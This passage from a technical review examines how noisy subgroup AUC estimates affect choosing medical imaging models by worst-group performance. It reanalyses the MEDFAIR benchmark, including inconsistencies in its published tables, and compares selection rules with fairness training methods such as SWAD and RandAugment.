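M2 and M3 have AUCs of 0.79 and 0.81 in group B, the worst-served group for both. Suppose that these are the true values and that the group has 20 positives and 180 negatives. If the developer measured the two models on separate patients, the standard error of the difference would be 0.086, and M2 would appear better than M3 about 41% of the time. If the developer measured both on the same patients and the two AUC estimates had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error would be 0.039, and M2 would appear better about 30% of the time. The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption. It should be high for two stopping points of one training run and lower for two different kinds of model.

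Pairing helps worst-group selection less when the worst group differs between candidates. If one model does worst on older patients and another on younger ones, their worst-group AUCs are computed on different people. The errors in the two estimates are then independent, and the standard error returns to 0.086.

Adu Bonsu's simulations show that formal tests are unreliable in very small groups. In subgroups of 25 patients, the test falsely indicated a difference between two models in 60.6% of runs, while the large-sample approximation predicted 29.2%. The two rates were closer in subgroups of about 200 or more. In the real data, 75% of the subgroups defined by one attribute had enough patients for an adequate test, compared with 31% of those defined by two attributes and none of those defined by three.

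### A simulation built to put the criteria in conflict

In *Shaky Prepend*, Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan (2026) tested the two approaches to tuning directly. Their algorithms predict a number from a position on a line, and the groups are overlapping stretches of that line. An algorithm starts with one prediction for everyone. It then finds a group whose predictions it could improve by a large enough amount, replaces the prediction for that group, and repeats until no such group remains. For most of the algorithms, the main setting to tune is how large the improvement must be.

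The researchers arranged the groups so that improving the overall result would conflict with improving the worst group. Most observations lie near 4.1, so the first prediction is close to 4. A single constant fits group 4, the smallest group, worst. Updating the prediction for group 3 improves the fit on one stretch of the line and lowers the total loss, but it also lowers the prediction where group 3 overlaps with group 4, which can raise group 4's loss. Settings tuned to minimize total loss tend to allow that update, while settings tuned to minimize the highest group loss often avoid it.

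Zhang and colleagues ran the simulation 20 times with 26,000 training points and 20 times with 260. In the large samples, tuning on worst-group loss gave a lower worst-group loss, and tuning on total loss gave a lower total loss. For Sleeping Expert, an algorithm that makes random choices as it predicts, worst-group tuning raised total loss substantially and lowered worst-group loss only slightly. In the small samples, worst-group tuning was unreliable, and for Sleeping Expert it could produce a higher worst-group loss than tuning on total loss did. Zhang and colleagues advise developers to tune for the measure they care about when they have plenty of validation data, and otherwise to consider total loss the safer guide, even if they care about the worst group.

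The experiment shows that this reversal can happen, but not how often, because the researchers built the conflict into the data. They also measured loss, not AUC. A group's average loss is calculated from all of its members, while the precision of its AUC depends mostly on how many positive cases it has. For an uncommon condition, worst-group AUC therefore probably requires a larger group than worst-group loss to be reliable.

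### Ways to reduce the noise

The most direct remedy is to use more patients for validation. With tenfold cross-validation, a group with 20 positives in each tenth of the development data contributes 200, and by the Hanley-McNeil formula the standard error of its AUC falls from 0.061 to about 0.019. The real gain may be smaller because the ten models share most of their training data. The developer also has to train every candidate ten times. Calculating the AUC within each fold and averaging the results is safer than pooling the scores, since the ten models may not put their scores on the same scale. Another proposal is to draw new splits for each evaluation, so that no candidate can benefit from one lucky split. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) mentions this proposal but finds no commonly agreed solution to over-fitting the validation data.

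Shrinkage moves each group's noisy result towards the average of the groups. A simple version replaces a subgroup AUC with

w × (subgroup AUC) + (1 − w) × (average of the subgroup AUCs), where w = τ² / (τ² + SE²),

and τ is the typical spread of the true AUCs between groups. If τ is 0.03, w is about 0.2 for a group with a standard error of 0.061 and 0.96 for one with 0.0061. When all groups have the same w, the lowest shrunken AUC is just w times the worst-group AUC plus (1 − w) times the average. Worst-group selection then becomes a compromise with the average, and the average counts for more when data are scarce. For M1 to M4, w = 0.2 gives M2 the highest value (0.834, against 0.830 for M3), while w = 0.96 leaves M3 in front.

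Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, tested a more elaborate form of pooling. They fit a statistical model to the classifier's scores, using each patient's outcome, group and other traits, and calculated the subgroup AUCs from that model. Data on older men and younger women can then help estimate the AUC for older women. The researchers simulated five million people, took samples of up to 10,000, and compared the results with the values in the full population. They also took samples of 5,000 from 96,229 hospital admissions of people with diabetes. Pooling usually gave more accurate AUCs, above all for the smallest groups. But when the statistical model was too simple for the data, pooling gave much larger errors than the ordinary estimates. Miller and colleagues could detect this by testing how well the model predicted scores that had not been used to fit it. For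 clinical trials, *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites simulations in which shrinkage gave much lower errors for treatment effects in subgroups. None of this work tests whether pooled estimates lead to a better choice of model.

A developer can also ignore differences that chance could explain. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) does this when deciding how many rounds of training to keep. It stops only when the estimated worst-group result falls more than 1.96 standard errors below the best so far, with the standard error based on the size of the worst group. For the example candidates, a developer could keep M1, the model with the highest overall AUC, unless another candidate's worst-group AUC was higher by 1.96 standard errors of the difference. With 20 positives in group B and a correlation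 of 0.8, the required gain is 0.076, so M3's advantage of 0.07 is not enough. With 2,000 positives, the required gain is 0.0076 and M3 replaces M1. The drawback is that the smaller the group, the larger the improvement needed to affect the choice.

Using the lower end of each group's confidence interval in place of its AUC has the reverse effect, because it prioritizes small groups whether or not the model serves them badly. For example, a group with a measured AUC of 0.85 from 20 positives and 180 negatives has a lower limit of 0.742, while a group with an AUC of 0.76 from 2,000 positives and 18,000 negatives has a lower limit of 0.747. The first group would count as the worst despite its higher measured AUC.

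Some studies set a minimum group size instead. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* required 20 labelled images, with at least one positive and one negative. That suits a study that tests each gap against chance, but it is far too low for selection. With one positive and 19 negatives, the standard error at an AUC of 0.80 is 0.28. A minimum number of positives is more useful. At the same AUC, the standard error falls to 0.03 with 83 positives and nine negatives for each positive. Lum and colleagues warn that leaving out small groups can further marginalize already marginalized people. Merging a small group with a similar one keeps its patients in the calculation, but the larger group will then dominate the result.

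The most direct evidence for a remedy comes from *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a study with many groups. It reports that on difficult image datasets, worst-group accuracy is often zero or very noisy across candidate models, so it gives little guidance for choosing among them. In a comparison for one training method, selecting by the average accuracy of the three worst groups gave significantly better worst-group accuracy on test data than selecting by worst-group accuracy. This result is for accuracy rather than AUC, and a three-group rule makes sense only when there are many more than three groups.

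*Valuing Winners* (2026) studies ways to correct the inflated estimate that arises when researchers pick the treatment with the best result in a randomized experiment. When the treatments performed similarly, cross-fitting removed the most bias. This method chooses the winner on one part of the data and measures it on another. A correction based on resampling the data had the lowest overall error.

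## The imaging benchmark that compared three selection rules

*MEDFAIR* directly compares three of these rules on real medical images: highest overall AUC, DTO, and minimax Pareto selection. Zong and colleagues took models from ordinary training, with no fairness method, and changed only the selection rule. Minimax Pareto selection is worst-group selection with a tie-break, so the experiment helps show whether choosing by worst-group AUC benefits the group that a model serves worst.

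### Nine datasets and 18 comparisons

The benchmark has ten public datasets. Two contain chest X-rays, CheXpert with 222,793 images and MIMIC-CXR with 370,955, and the model has to tell whether an X-ray shows any abnormality. HAM10000 and Fitzpatrick17k contain skin images, which the model classifies as malignant or benign. PAPILA contains photographs of the back of the eye for detecting glaucoma, and OCT contains retinal scans for detecting macular degeneration. COVID-CT-MD contains lung scans of people with COVID-19, other pneumonia or neither. With OL3I, the model predicts heart disease within a year from a scan of the abdomen. The last two datasets contain brain scans from the Alzheimer's study ADNI, one from 1.5 tesla MRI machines and the other from stronger 3 tesla machines.

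Zong and colleagues grouped patients by age, sex, race or skin type, depending on what each dataset records. Their comparison of selection rules covers 18 pairs of a dataset and a patient attribute, drawn from nine datasets. It excludes the 3-tesla brain scans, a set of only 182 images from 80 patients.

The models were ResNet-18 networks, a fairly small design for image recognition. They were already trained on everyday photographs or, for three-dimensional scans, on video clips. Each pair had 20 tuning runs, in which a search program used the results of earlier runs to pick the next learning rate.

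### The average ranks and the critical difference

For each pair, Zong and colleagues ranked the three rules from 1 (best) to 3 (worst) on overall AUC, worst-group AUC and the AUC gap. They then averaged each rule's ranks over the 18 pairs.

| Selection rule | Average rank, overall AUC | Average rank, worst-group AUC | Average rank, AUC gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall AUC | 1.56 | 2.53 | 2.29 |
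| DTO | 2.19 | 1.93 | 2.05 |
| Minimax Pareto | 2.29 | 1.49 | 1.65 |

Ranks make it possible to combine datasets with very different AUC levels, but they discard the size of each difference, so a gain of 0.001 counts as much as a gain of 0.08.

If the three rules were equally good, each would have an average rank of about 2. Researchers use the Friedman test to check whether the averages are further apart than chance would explain, and then the Nemenyi test to see which rules differ. Under the Nemenyi test, two rules differ significantly if their average ranks are at least a critical difference apart. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, gives the formula

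critical difference = q × √( k(k + 1) / (6N) ),

where k is the number of rules, N is the number of comparisons, and q is a constant that depends on k. For three rules and a 5% significance level, q is 2.343, so the critical difference is 2.343 × √(12/108) = 0.78.

On worst-group AUC, minimax Pareto selection is significantly ahead of the overall rule, by 1.04 (2.53 − 1.49). DTO's lead of 0.60 over the overall rule is not significant. On overall AUC, minimax Pareto selection is behind the overall rule by 0.73 (2.29 − 1.56), just under the threshold for significance. Its 0.64 advantage on the AUC gap is not significant either. Based on these figures, the researchers' conference poster states that max-min fairness "can be significantly improved" by changing only the selection rule.

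The results give weaker support to the claim that the change does not lower overall AUC. If the average rank of minimax Pareto selection on overall AUC had been 2.35 instead of 2.29, that loss would have been statistically significant too. One might expect a rank difference of 0.73 from a real but modest loss measured on 18 pairs.

### The results pair by pair

An appendix to the paper gives the AUCs that the ranks are based on, multiplied by 100, so one point is an AUC of 0.01. The last two columns below show what changed when minimax Pareto selection replaced the overall rule.

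| Dataset and attribute | Worst-group AUC, overall rule | Worst-group AUC, minimax Pareto | Change in worst-group AUC | Change in overall AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, age | 78.01 | 78.36 | +0.35 | −1.41 |
| CheXpert, sex | 88.12 | 88.70 | +0.58 | −0.11 |
| CheXpert, race | 87.53 | 87.84 | +0.31 | −0.72 |
| MIMIC-CXR, age | 80.64 | 81.06 | +0.42 | +0.27 |
| MIMIC-CXR, sex | 85.40 | 85.62 | +0.22 | −0.65 |
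| MIMIC-CXR, race | 85.44 | 85.52 | +0.08 | −0.78 |
| HAM10000, age | 76.77 | 77.53 | +0.76 | +0.77 |
| HAM10000, sex | 84.07 | 83.12 | −0.95 | +1.05 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin type | 91.37 | 90.67 | −0.70 | +1.13 |
| OL3I, age | 57.94 | 58.43 | +0.49 | −2.55 |
| OL3I, sex | 67.41 | 68.93 | +1.52 | −0.38 |
| ADNI 1.5T, age | 87.53 | 92.38 | +4.85 | −0.63 |
| ADNI 1.5T, sex | 76.97 | 78.52 | +1.55 | −1.41 |
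| PAPILA, age | 55.88 | 53.22 | −2.66 | −1.29 |
| PAPILA, sex | 73.14 | 78.52 | +5.38 | +0.39 |
| OCT, age | 98.25 | 91.44 | −6.81 | −2.45 |
| COVID-CT-MD, age | 57.03 | 65.00 | +7.97 | −1.96 |
| COVID-CT-MD, sex | 69.48 | 75.34 | +5.86 | +1.08 |

Minimax Pareto selection gave the higher worst-group AUC in 14 of the 18 pairs. The average gain was 1.1 points and the median was 0.5. Overall AUC fell in 12 pairs, and the average loss across all 18 was 0.5 points. DTO's average changes were smaller, with a gain of 0.4 points in worst-group AUC and a loss of 0.4 points in overall AUC.

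Minimax Pareto selection picks the candidate with the highest worst-group AUC on the validation set, so no other rule can do better there. Its four losses therefore come from differences between the validation and test data, or between training runs with different seeds. The overall rule has the same problem, since in six pairs it produced a lower overall AUC than minimax Pareto selection. *Can Fairness be Automated?* (2023), a paper on automated model tuning, warns that for small groups, candidates on the Pareto front in validation may no longer be on it in testing.

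The average gain of 1.1 points also depends heavily on one dataset. The 18 changes add up to 19.2 points, and 13.8 of those come from the two COVID-CT-MD pairs, which are based on only 305 scans. Without these pairs, the average gain is 0.3 points.

### Small gains on large datasets

The six chest X-ray pairs include by far the most patients, and their results are the most consistent. Worst-group AUC rose in all six, by 0.1 to 0.6 points, averaging 0.3. Overall AUC fell in five, and the average change across all six was a drop of 0.6 points. Someone who puts the worst-served group first may still prefer minimax Pareto selection here, but the gain for that group is small, and the loss for patients as a whole is larger.

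The gains on CheXpert are only 0.3 to 0.6 points, which is hard to separate from chance. The validation set would include about 9,000 CheXpert images of women, roughly 930 of them without an abnormality. With those counts, the Hanley-McNeil formula gives a standard error of about 0.4 points for an AUC of 88, though comparing two models on the same patients reduces the error.

The overall rule's results also suggest noise. Ordinary training and selection by overall AUC don't use patient groups, though the early-stopping criterion does. Apart from the effect of early stopping, results for age and sex within a dataset should therefore differ only by chance. On CheXpert, the rule's overall AUC was 89.5 in the age experiment, 89.0 in the sex experiment and 88.6 in the race experiment. On MIMIC-CXR, the three values ranged from 86.1 to 87.1. These spreads of 0.9 and 1.0 points are larger than any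 of the six gains in worst-group AUC.

A large dataset can also contain very small groups. The paper lists five age bands for the X-ray datasets, and patients up to the age of 20 make up only 0.8% of CheXpert. A validation set with a tenth of the data would include about 180 of their images, about 38 of them with no abnormality. If this were the worst-served band, its validation AUC would have a standard error of nearly 4 points, ten times the gain of 0.35 found for age. In HAM10000, the youngest band contains 241 images, and only one is malignant. That image can be in only one of the training, validation and test sets, so researchers could not both choose a model for this group and show that the choice had helped, whatever selection rule they used.

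### Large swings on small datasets

The other 12 pairs range from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 8.0. The PAPILA dataset shows why the range is so wide. For *PAPILA*, Kovalyk, Morales-Sánchez and colleagues (2022) photographed both eyes of 244 patients at a hospital in Murcia, Spain, and diagnosed each eye separately. Zong and colleagues left out the 68 eyes with suspected glaucoma, which leaves 420 images, 87 of them with glaucoma. Only 15 of the 178 images from the younger group, patients up to about 60, show the disease.

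Zong and colleagues used 70% of PAPILA for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. That leaves one or two glaucoma images from the younger group for validation. If there is only one, the group's AUC changes by about 6 points each time that image moves past a healthy one in the ranking, so one learning rate can look much better than another because of a single pair of images.

The problem may be worse than the image count suggests, because many of these images come from the same people. Kovalyk and colleagues count nine eyes with glaucoma among patients under 58, from five to nine patients. Both eyes of a patient rightly go into the same set, so two glaucoma images in validation may come from one person. If the 15 images in the younger group belong to ten patients, a random tenth of the patients would include none of them about 35% of the time, and the group would then have no AUC.

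The test set is also very small, with about three glaucoma images and 33 healthy ones from the younger group, which makes 99 glaucoma-healthy pairs. With so few images, an AUC of 55 has a standard error of about 18 points. Minimax Pareto selection lost 2.66 points on PAPILA when patients were grouped by age, which corresponds to fewer than three of the 99 pairs. That result is almost no evidence of whether the rule is good or bad for younger patients.

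The largest gain, 7.97 points, was on COVID-CT-MD, which includes 82 scans of people over 60, about half of them from patients with COVID-19. Using a tenth of these scans for validation would give four positives and four negatives, or 16 pairs, so the AUC would again move in steps of about 6 points. A test set of 20% would have about nine positives and eight negatives. At an AUC of 60, its standard error would be 14 points, so the gain is just over half a standard error.

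The largest loss, on OCT, may have a different cause. The overall rule reached a worst-group AUC of 98.25, so the task was nearly solved. The group aged over 75 has 33 scans with macular degeneration, which leaves about three for validation and 57 pairs to rank. Several candidates could easily have ranked all 57 correctly. A rule based on worst-group AUC can't separate those candidates, so it would choose among them more or less at random, although some would do worse on new patients.

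The differences between attributes are also much larger here than in the X-ray data. The overall rule gave an overall AUC of 66 in the age experiment and 81 in the sex experiment on PAPILA, and 92 and 83 on ADNI. Neither the rule nor the training method used these attributes, so the differences of 15 and 9 points come from early stopping and chance. Given differences that large, a gap of a few points between selection rules is unremarkable.

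### Errors in the published figures

Some of the appendix figures can't be right. For ADNI by sex, minimax Pareto selection has a worst-group AUC of 78.52 and an AUC gap of 24.90, so the average AUC of the better-served sex would be 103.42, above the maximum of 100. The gap of 24.90 also appears in the row for PAPILA by age, so someone probably copied it from there.

PAPILA by sex has a similar problem. Its overall and worst-group AUCs under minimax Pareto selection, 81.36 and 78.52, match those for ADNI by sex to two decimals. A second appendix table covering the same models has different figures for PAPILA by sex. This matters for the results above because the 5.38-point gain on that pair is one of the four largest.

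The two tables also disagree on CheXpert by sex. The table comparing selection rules gives an overall AUC of 88.90 and a worst-group AUC of 88.70, while the second table gives 88.09 and 88.07. Transposed digits would explain both differences. With the second table's values, minimax Pareto selection loses 0.05 points for the worst-served sex instead of gaining 0.58.

The average ranks are also inconsistent. The ranks of the three rules must add up to 6 for every pair, so their averages must too, but the averages add up to 5.95 for worst-group AUC and 6.04 for overall AUC. Rounding can't account for either difference. Ranking the rules again from the printed AUCs gives averages of 2.44 for the overall rule, 2.06 for DTO and 1.50 for minimax Pareto on worst-group AUC, and 1.61, 2.17 and 2.22, in the same order, on overall AUC.

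With the second table's values for PAPILA and CheXpert, minimax Pareto selection wins on worst-group AUC in 13 of the 18 pairs, with an average gain of about 1.0 point, but its average loss in overall AUC rises from 0.5 to about 0.75 points. The difference in average rank between minimax Pareto selection and the overall rule becomes 0.83 on both measures. This exceeds the critical difference of 0.78, so the worst-group gain and the overall loss are both statistically significant. The worst-group finding still holds, but the corrections undermine the claim that minimax Pareto selection does not significantly reduce overall AUC.

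### How much 18 pairs can prove

*Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) shows that the Nemenyi test's result for two methods depends on which other methods are in the comparison. In one example, two algorithms each win on 10 of 20 datasets by the same margin, and a direct comparison finds no difference. When three more algorithms are added, the test finds a significant difference between the original two, because the added algorithms often rank between them in one half of the datasets but not in the other.

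DTO can have this effect in *MEDFAIR*. In seven pairs, its worst-group AUC was between those of the other two rules, so minimax Pareto selection ranked first and the overall rule third. Without DTO, the overall rule would have ranked second. Benavoli and colleagues recommend tests that use only the two methods being compared, such as the sign test, which counts wins, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also takes into account the relative sizes of the differences.

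The results of these tests are mixed. If two rules were equally good, one of them would win at least 14 of 18 pairs about 3% of the time, so the difference in the original figures is significant under the sign test. The corrections reduce the wins to 13, which raises the probability to about 10%. The Wilcoxon test gives about 10% even on the original figures, because two of the four losses, on OCT and PAPILA, are among the larger changes.

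All of these tests assume independent comparisons, and the 18 pairs are not independent. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR each supply three pairs that use largely the same images. Repeating the training with three seeds doesn't help, since Demšar points out that repeated runs on overlapping training data are not independent either. If each dataset's changes are averaged and counted once, worst-group AUC rises in six datasets and falls in three. Two equally good rules would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. When ranks are first averaged within each dataset, the average ranks of minimax Pareto selection and the overall rule differ by 0.70, which is less than the critical difference of 1.10 for nine datasets.

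The direction of the result is still plausible, because a rule that targets worst-group AUC should tend to raise it, and it did so in most of the pairs. The data can't establish the size of the benefit, which could range from negligible to a few points depending on the dataset.

### The candidates that the rules could choose from

The early-stopping criterion is the more serious of two design features that limit how far the results apply elsewhere. Every run stopped on worst-group AUC, including the runs from which the overall rule chose, so the "overall" models were already partly tuned for the worst-served group. A developer who also used overall AUC to decide when to stop might get a lower worst-group AUC, in which case the experiment understates the benefit of using worst-group AUC for both stopping and selection.

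The stopping criterion could also have done harm. In the PAPILA age experiment, one or two glaucoma images might have made a run stop too early or too late. This would have affected all three rules, and it might help explain why the overall AUC was so much lower than in the sex experiment, where the validation set had three or four glaucoma images from men and about five from women. Only a second set of runs, stopped by overall AUC, could separate these effects.

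The selection rules also had little variety to choose from. Zong and colleagues found that the best learning rate was around 0.0001 for nearly all methods, and they used the same optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the model's numbers during training, for every model. Candidates that differ only in learning rate may all favor the same groups to a similar degree, in which case switching rules can achieve little. Tan and colleagues searched over two optimizers, SGD and Adam, as well as learning rates and weight decay, a setting that keeps the model's numbers small. They found that the choice of optimizer consistently affected the trade-off between fairness and overall performance.

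A broader search would therefore probably produce candidates that differ more in how well they perform on each group, so worst-group selection would help more. On a dataset the size of PAPILA, worst-group selection would also be more likely to pick a model that ranked one or two images correctly by luck.

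## Selection rules compared with fairness methods

Zong and colleagues also used one rule, minimax Pareto selection, to choose every model, and replaced ordinary training with each of ten other methods. They concluded that the rule has a significant effect on fairness and that the methods do not, which their significance tests support. However, the best method raised the worst-served group's AUC more than the change of rule did, while the other nine lowered it on average.

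### Ten methods under one rule

The ranks below run from 1 (best) to 11 and are averages over the same 18 pairs of dataset and patient attribute. The last column is the average change in worst-group AUC, in points, compared with ordinary training under the same selection rule.

| Method | What it does | Average rank, worst-group AUC | Average rank, overall AUC | Average change in worst-group AUC |
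|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | averages the model's numbers over many training steps | 2.79 | 2.80 | +1.9 |
| LAFTR | penalizes representations that reveal the group | 4.55 | 5.25 | −0.8 |
| ODR | separates information about diagnosis and group | 4.79 | 4.74 | −0.7 |
| Ordinary training | minimizes average error | 5.12 | 4.63 | |
| GroupDRO | minimizes the error of the worst group | 5.69 | 6.32 | −0.6 |
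| Resampling | shows smaller groups more often | 6.13 | 5.52 | −2.2 |
| CFair | balances error rates and aligns representations across groups | 6.60 | 6.22 | −1.5 |
| LNL | removes group information from the representation | 7.05 | 7.80 | −3.0 |
| DomainInd | gives each group its own output stage | 7.10 | 6.72 | −4.4 |
| SAM | looks for numbers whose neighbors also give a low error | 7.83 | 7.67 | −4.0 |
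| EnD | separates group information from the rest | 8.19 | 8.33 | −5.3 |

GroupDRO targets worst-group performance, as worst-group selection does, but during training, and it still ranked behind ordinary training. LAFTR and ODR ranked slightly ahead of ordinary training but did worse on average, because their shortfalls were larger than their gains.

SWAD was designed to help models handle new kinds of data, and it does not use group labels. It averages the model's weights over a long run of training steps, instead of keeping those from a single step as ordinary training does, and uses the validation loss to decide where the run starts and ends. The aim is to find weights that can change slightly with little effect on the model's error, since such models tend to work better on new data. SWAD had the highest worst-group AUC of all eleven methods in 12 of the 18 pairs.

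Some of the averages depend on results that look odd. For CheXpert by age, the worst-group AUCs of the eleven methods range from 54.6 to 84.5, although their overall AUCs all lie between 84.9 and 88.8. This may be because the runs did not all divide patients into the same age bands. Leaving out the age results for both chest X-ray datasets changes the size of the averages but not their signs.

The tuning budget also favored ordinary training. Every method had 20 runs, but ordinary training had one setting to tune and ODR had five.

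### Significance and size

SWAD led ordinary training by 2.33 in average rank on worst-group AUC. This was not significant, because the critical difference for 11 methods and 18 pairs is 3.56 (Demšar's formula, 3.219 × √(132/108)). Changing the selection rule gave a lead of only 1.04, but this was significant because the critical difference for three rules was 0.78.

A significant lead means that a method ranks consistently better across datasets, not that it gains more AUC. On HAM10000 by age, changing the selection rule raised worst-group AUC by only 0.8 points, to 77.5. Replacing ordinary training with SWAD then raised it by another 9.1 points, to 86.7. By sex, changing the rule lowered worst-group AUC by 0.95 points, and SWAD raised it by 8.0. The test set has about 53 malignant images from women, fewer than from men, so the standard error is about 3.4 points at an AUC of 85. A gain of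 8 points is therefore unlikely to be chance.

To compare the two effects, the figures below average over the patient attributes in each dataset. The published comparison of selection rules contains copying errors, so the figures for the ordinary model under minimax Pareto selection come from the table that compares the methods.

| Dataset | Images or scans | Effect of changing the rule | Effect of SWAD |
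|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 370,955 | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| CheXpert | 222,793 | +0.2 | +2.5 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 16,012 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| HAM10000 | 9,948 | −0.1 | +8.6 |
| OL3I | 8,139 | +1.0 | −0.8 |
| ADNI 1.5T | 550 | +3.2 | −0.4 |
| PAPILA | 420 | +1.1 | +0.9 |
| OCT | 384 | −6.8 | +0.5 |
| COVID-CT-MD | 305 | +6.9 | +3.1 |

On the four largest datasets, changing the selection rule moved worst-group AUC by between −0.7 and +0.2 points, while SWAD raised it every time. The rule had large effects only on the small, noisy datasets. SWAD's results are noisy there too. Its average effects on ADNI and PAPILA are small because a loss of more than 10 points for one attribute offsets a gain of about the same size for the other.

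SWAD beat ordinary training in 14 of the 18 pairs, the same record that minimax Pareto selection had against the overall rule in the published figures. The sign test therefore gives a p-value of about 3% for both. SWAD has to meet a stricter standard because it was the best of ten methods. If all ten were no better than ordinary training, the chance that at least one would win 14 or more pairs could be as high as 15%. The verdicts on SWAD and on the rule differ more because of the number of options in each test than because of how often each helped.

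By these figures, minimax Pareto selection lowered the overall AUC of ordinary training by an average of 0.7 points on the six chest X-ray pairs, and SWAD raised it by 0.7. A developer who adopted both would have had the same average overall AUC as with ordinary training and the overall rule, and a higher worst-group AUC in all six pairs.

### How the rule can cancel a method

The selection rule also determines which version of a fairness method a study reports. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) compared ordinary training with nine alternatives on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. They trained models to recognize an X-ray with no abnormality, a collapsed lung or a fracture, and grouped patients by race and ethnicity, sex, and four age bands. They used worst-group AUC, averaged over five folds, to decide when to stop training and which settings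 to choose.

Data balancing, a form of resampling, was the simplest alternative, and no other method significantly beat it on any measure. It was sometimes better than ordinary training, especially on AUC. GroupDRO did not significantly improve the worst group's results, and neither did two methods that give extra weight to patients the model gets wrong. The two reweighting methods also produced less accurate probabilities.

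Four of the methods aim for equalized odds, which means the model correctly identifies the same share of positive cases in every group, and the same share of negative cases. Three of them add a penalty to the training error, and the developer sets its strength. At zero strength, all three are the same as data balancing. Zhang and colleagues noticed that these methods were not closing the gaps between groups. This happened because selecting by worst-group AUC had favored models with weak penalties, which differed little from data balancing.

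They then looked at the whole range of penalty strengths. A strong penalty shrank the gaps to zero by levelling down. AUC fell sharply, the predicted probabilities became less accurate, and no group gained on any measure except the share of positives caught, which rose only with a matching fall in the share of negatives cleared. The researchers selected by worst-group AUC and reported that the methods add nothing to balancing. If they had selected from the same trained models for the smallest gap in error rates, they would have reported that the methods achieve equalized odds.

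The study does not measure how much worst-group selection itself helps, because the researchers used it throughout. Ordinary training and data balancing had a fixed learning rate of 0.0001 and no other setting to tune, so for these two methods worst-group selection only determined when training stopped.

Label errors limit what both fairness methods and selection rules can achieve. A radiologist checked 1,200 reports that an automatic labelling program had marked as showing no abnormality, and agreed with the label on only 64.1%. Agreement was lowest for patients over 80, the age band with the lowest AUC, and highest for those aged 18 to 40. Part of the older group's low AUC may therefore reflect wrong labels, and selecting models for a higher AUC in that group may favour those that reproduce the program's mistakes.

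### Nearly identical models with different gaps

A selection rule can help only if the candidate models differ in how they treat the groups. Forde, Cooper and colleagues (2021) were early to argue, in *Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications*, that models do differ in this way, and that the measure used to compare them can therefore disadvantage some groups.

They illustrate the point with three imaginary skin cancer models from an earlier survey.

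| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| A2 | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| A3 | 86% | 86% | 86% |

Most people in the survey called A1 the fairest. Selecting by overall accuracy also gives A1, while selecting by worst-group accuracy gives A2 and selecting by the smallest gap gives A3. Forde and colleagues ask what would change if the disease were breast cancer, which is far more common in women. A2's extra point of accuracy for women might then make it the better choice, if it meant fewer missed cancers. Accuracy alone can't show whether it does, because it doesn't separate missed cancers from false alarms.

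They trained 50 copies of CheXNet, a network that detects 14 kinds of finding in chest X-rays. The copies had the same settings and differed only in the random seed, which here affected nothing but the order of the images. They kept the findings with more than 50 positive test images for each sex. For each finding, the 50 models' AUCs differed by at most 0.023, so a developer would have regarded the models as interchangeable.

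The researchers then gave each model a cutoff, chosen on training data to balance missed cases against false alarms, and compared the share of positive cases it detected in men and women. This share differed by up to 0.29 between the sexes. For one finding, the difference varied by 0.23 across random seeds.

That last figure is a range over 50 models, which makes the variation look larger than a developer would usually see. If the 50 differences were normally distributed, a range of 0.23 would correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.05, so two typical seeds would differ by several percentage points. Selection by worst-group AUC would not detect the part of the variation that comes from the models' different cutoffs. The researchers measured the differences on test data and did not use them to choose a model, so their results show that the candidates differed, but not that a seed with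 a small difference on validation data would also have a small one on new patients.

They did not find the same variation on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, where the accuracy for a class changed by a few percentage points rather than tens. They suggest that years of tuning on such benchmarks may hide the problem.

### A stronger baseline and 13 methods

Tan and colleagues tested fairness methods against a more carefully tuned baseline than earlier studies had used. Their seven datasets were four of faces or people, the skin datasets HAM10000 and Fitzpatrick17k, and Waterbirds, which shows birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They ran 100 to 200 searches for each method on each dataset and averaged the results over five runs. They chose the baseline model by DTO and models from the 13 other methods by the "fairness without harm" procedure, which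 sorts candidates by whether each group gains or loses.

Most methods did not reliably beat ordinary training. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, only two of the 13 methods had higher worst-group accuracy than the ordinary model, by at most 0.13 points. Rankings also varied between datasets. MCDP, which penalizes differences between the groups' scores, had the highest worst-group AUC of any method on Fitzpatrick17k (90.5) and the lowest on HAM10000 (80.3), although both datasets were used to test recognition of malignant skin conditions.

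Ten of the 13 methods raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Tan and colleagues infer that a misleading background is easier to correct than a difference between groups of people, and that studies relying on datasets like Waterbirds may overstate how well fairness methods work.

RandAugment, which applies random changes such as rotations to the training images, performed best. The researchers left out its color changes because they could have altered skin tone. RandAugment raised overall performance on all seven datasets. Worst-group performance rose on six and stayed the same on HAM10000, with an average gain of 0.7 points. Like SWAD, RandAugment does not use group labels.

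Tan and colleagues say RandAugment improves parity as well as performance, but the gap in accuracy or AUC between the groups widened on five of the seven datasets. Both groups gained, but the better-served group usually gained more. RandAugment therefore succeeds by the standard of max-min fairness but mostly fails by the standard of equal performance.

Choosing a different optimizer often mattered more than choosing a fairness method. In a separate test, the researchers trained ordinary models with four optimizers. The gap in worst-group performance between the best and worst optimizer was 0.9 points on CelebA, 3.4 on Waterbirds, and 2.2 on average. Some of this gap is noise, since results on the smaller datasets varied by a point or two between runs. The main comparison searched over only two of the four optimizers, SGD and Adam. On Fitzpatrick17k, ordinary training with AdamW reached a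 worst-group AUC of 90.5, slightly above RandAugment's 90.2 in the main comparison. A wider search could have strengthened the ordinary-training baseline in the main comparison, although it might also have helped the other methods.

For each method, Tan and colleagues also counted the datasets on which the chosen model fell into the same zone on validation and test data. The printed counts add up to 49 of 91, but the denominator should be at most 90 because OxonFair has no result for FairFace, a dataset with seven classes. RandAugment matched on all seven datasets, and the other methods together matched about half the time.

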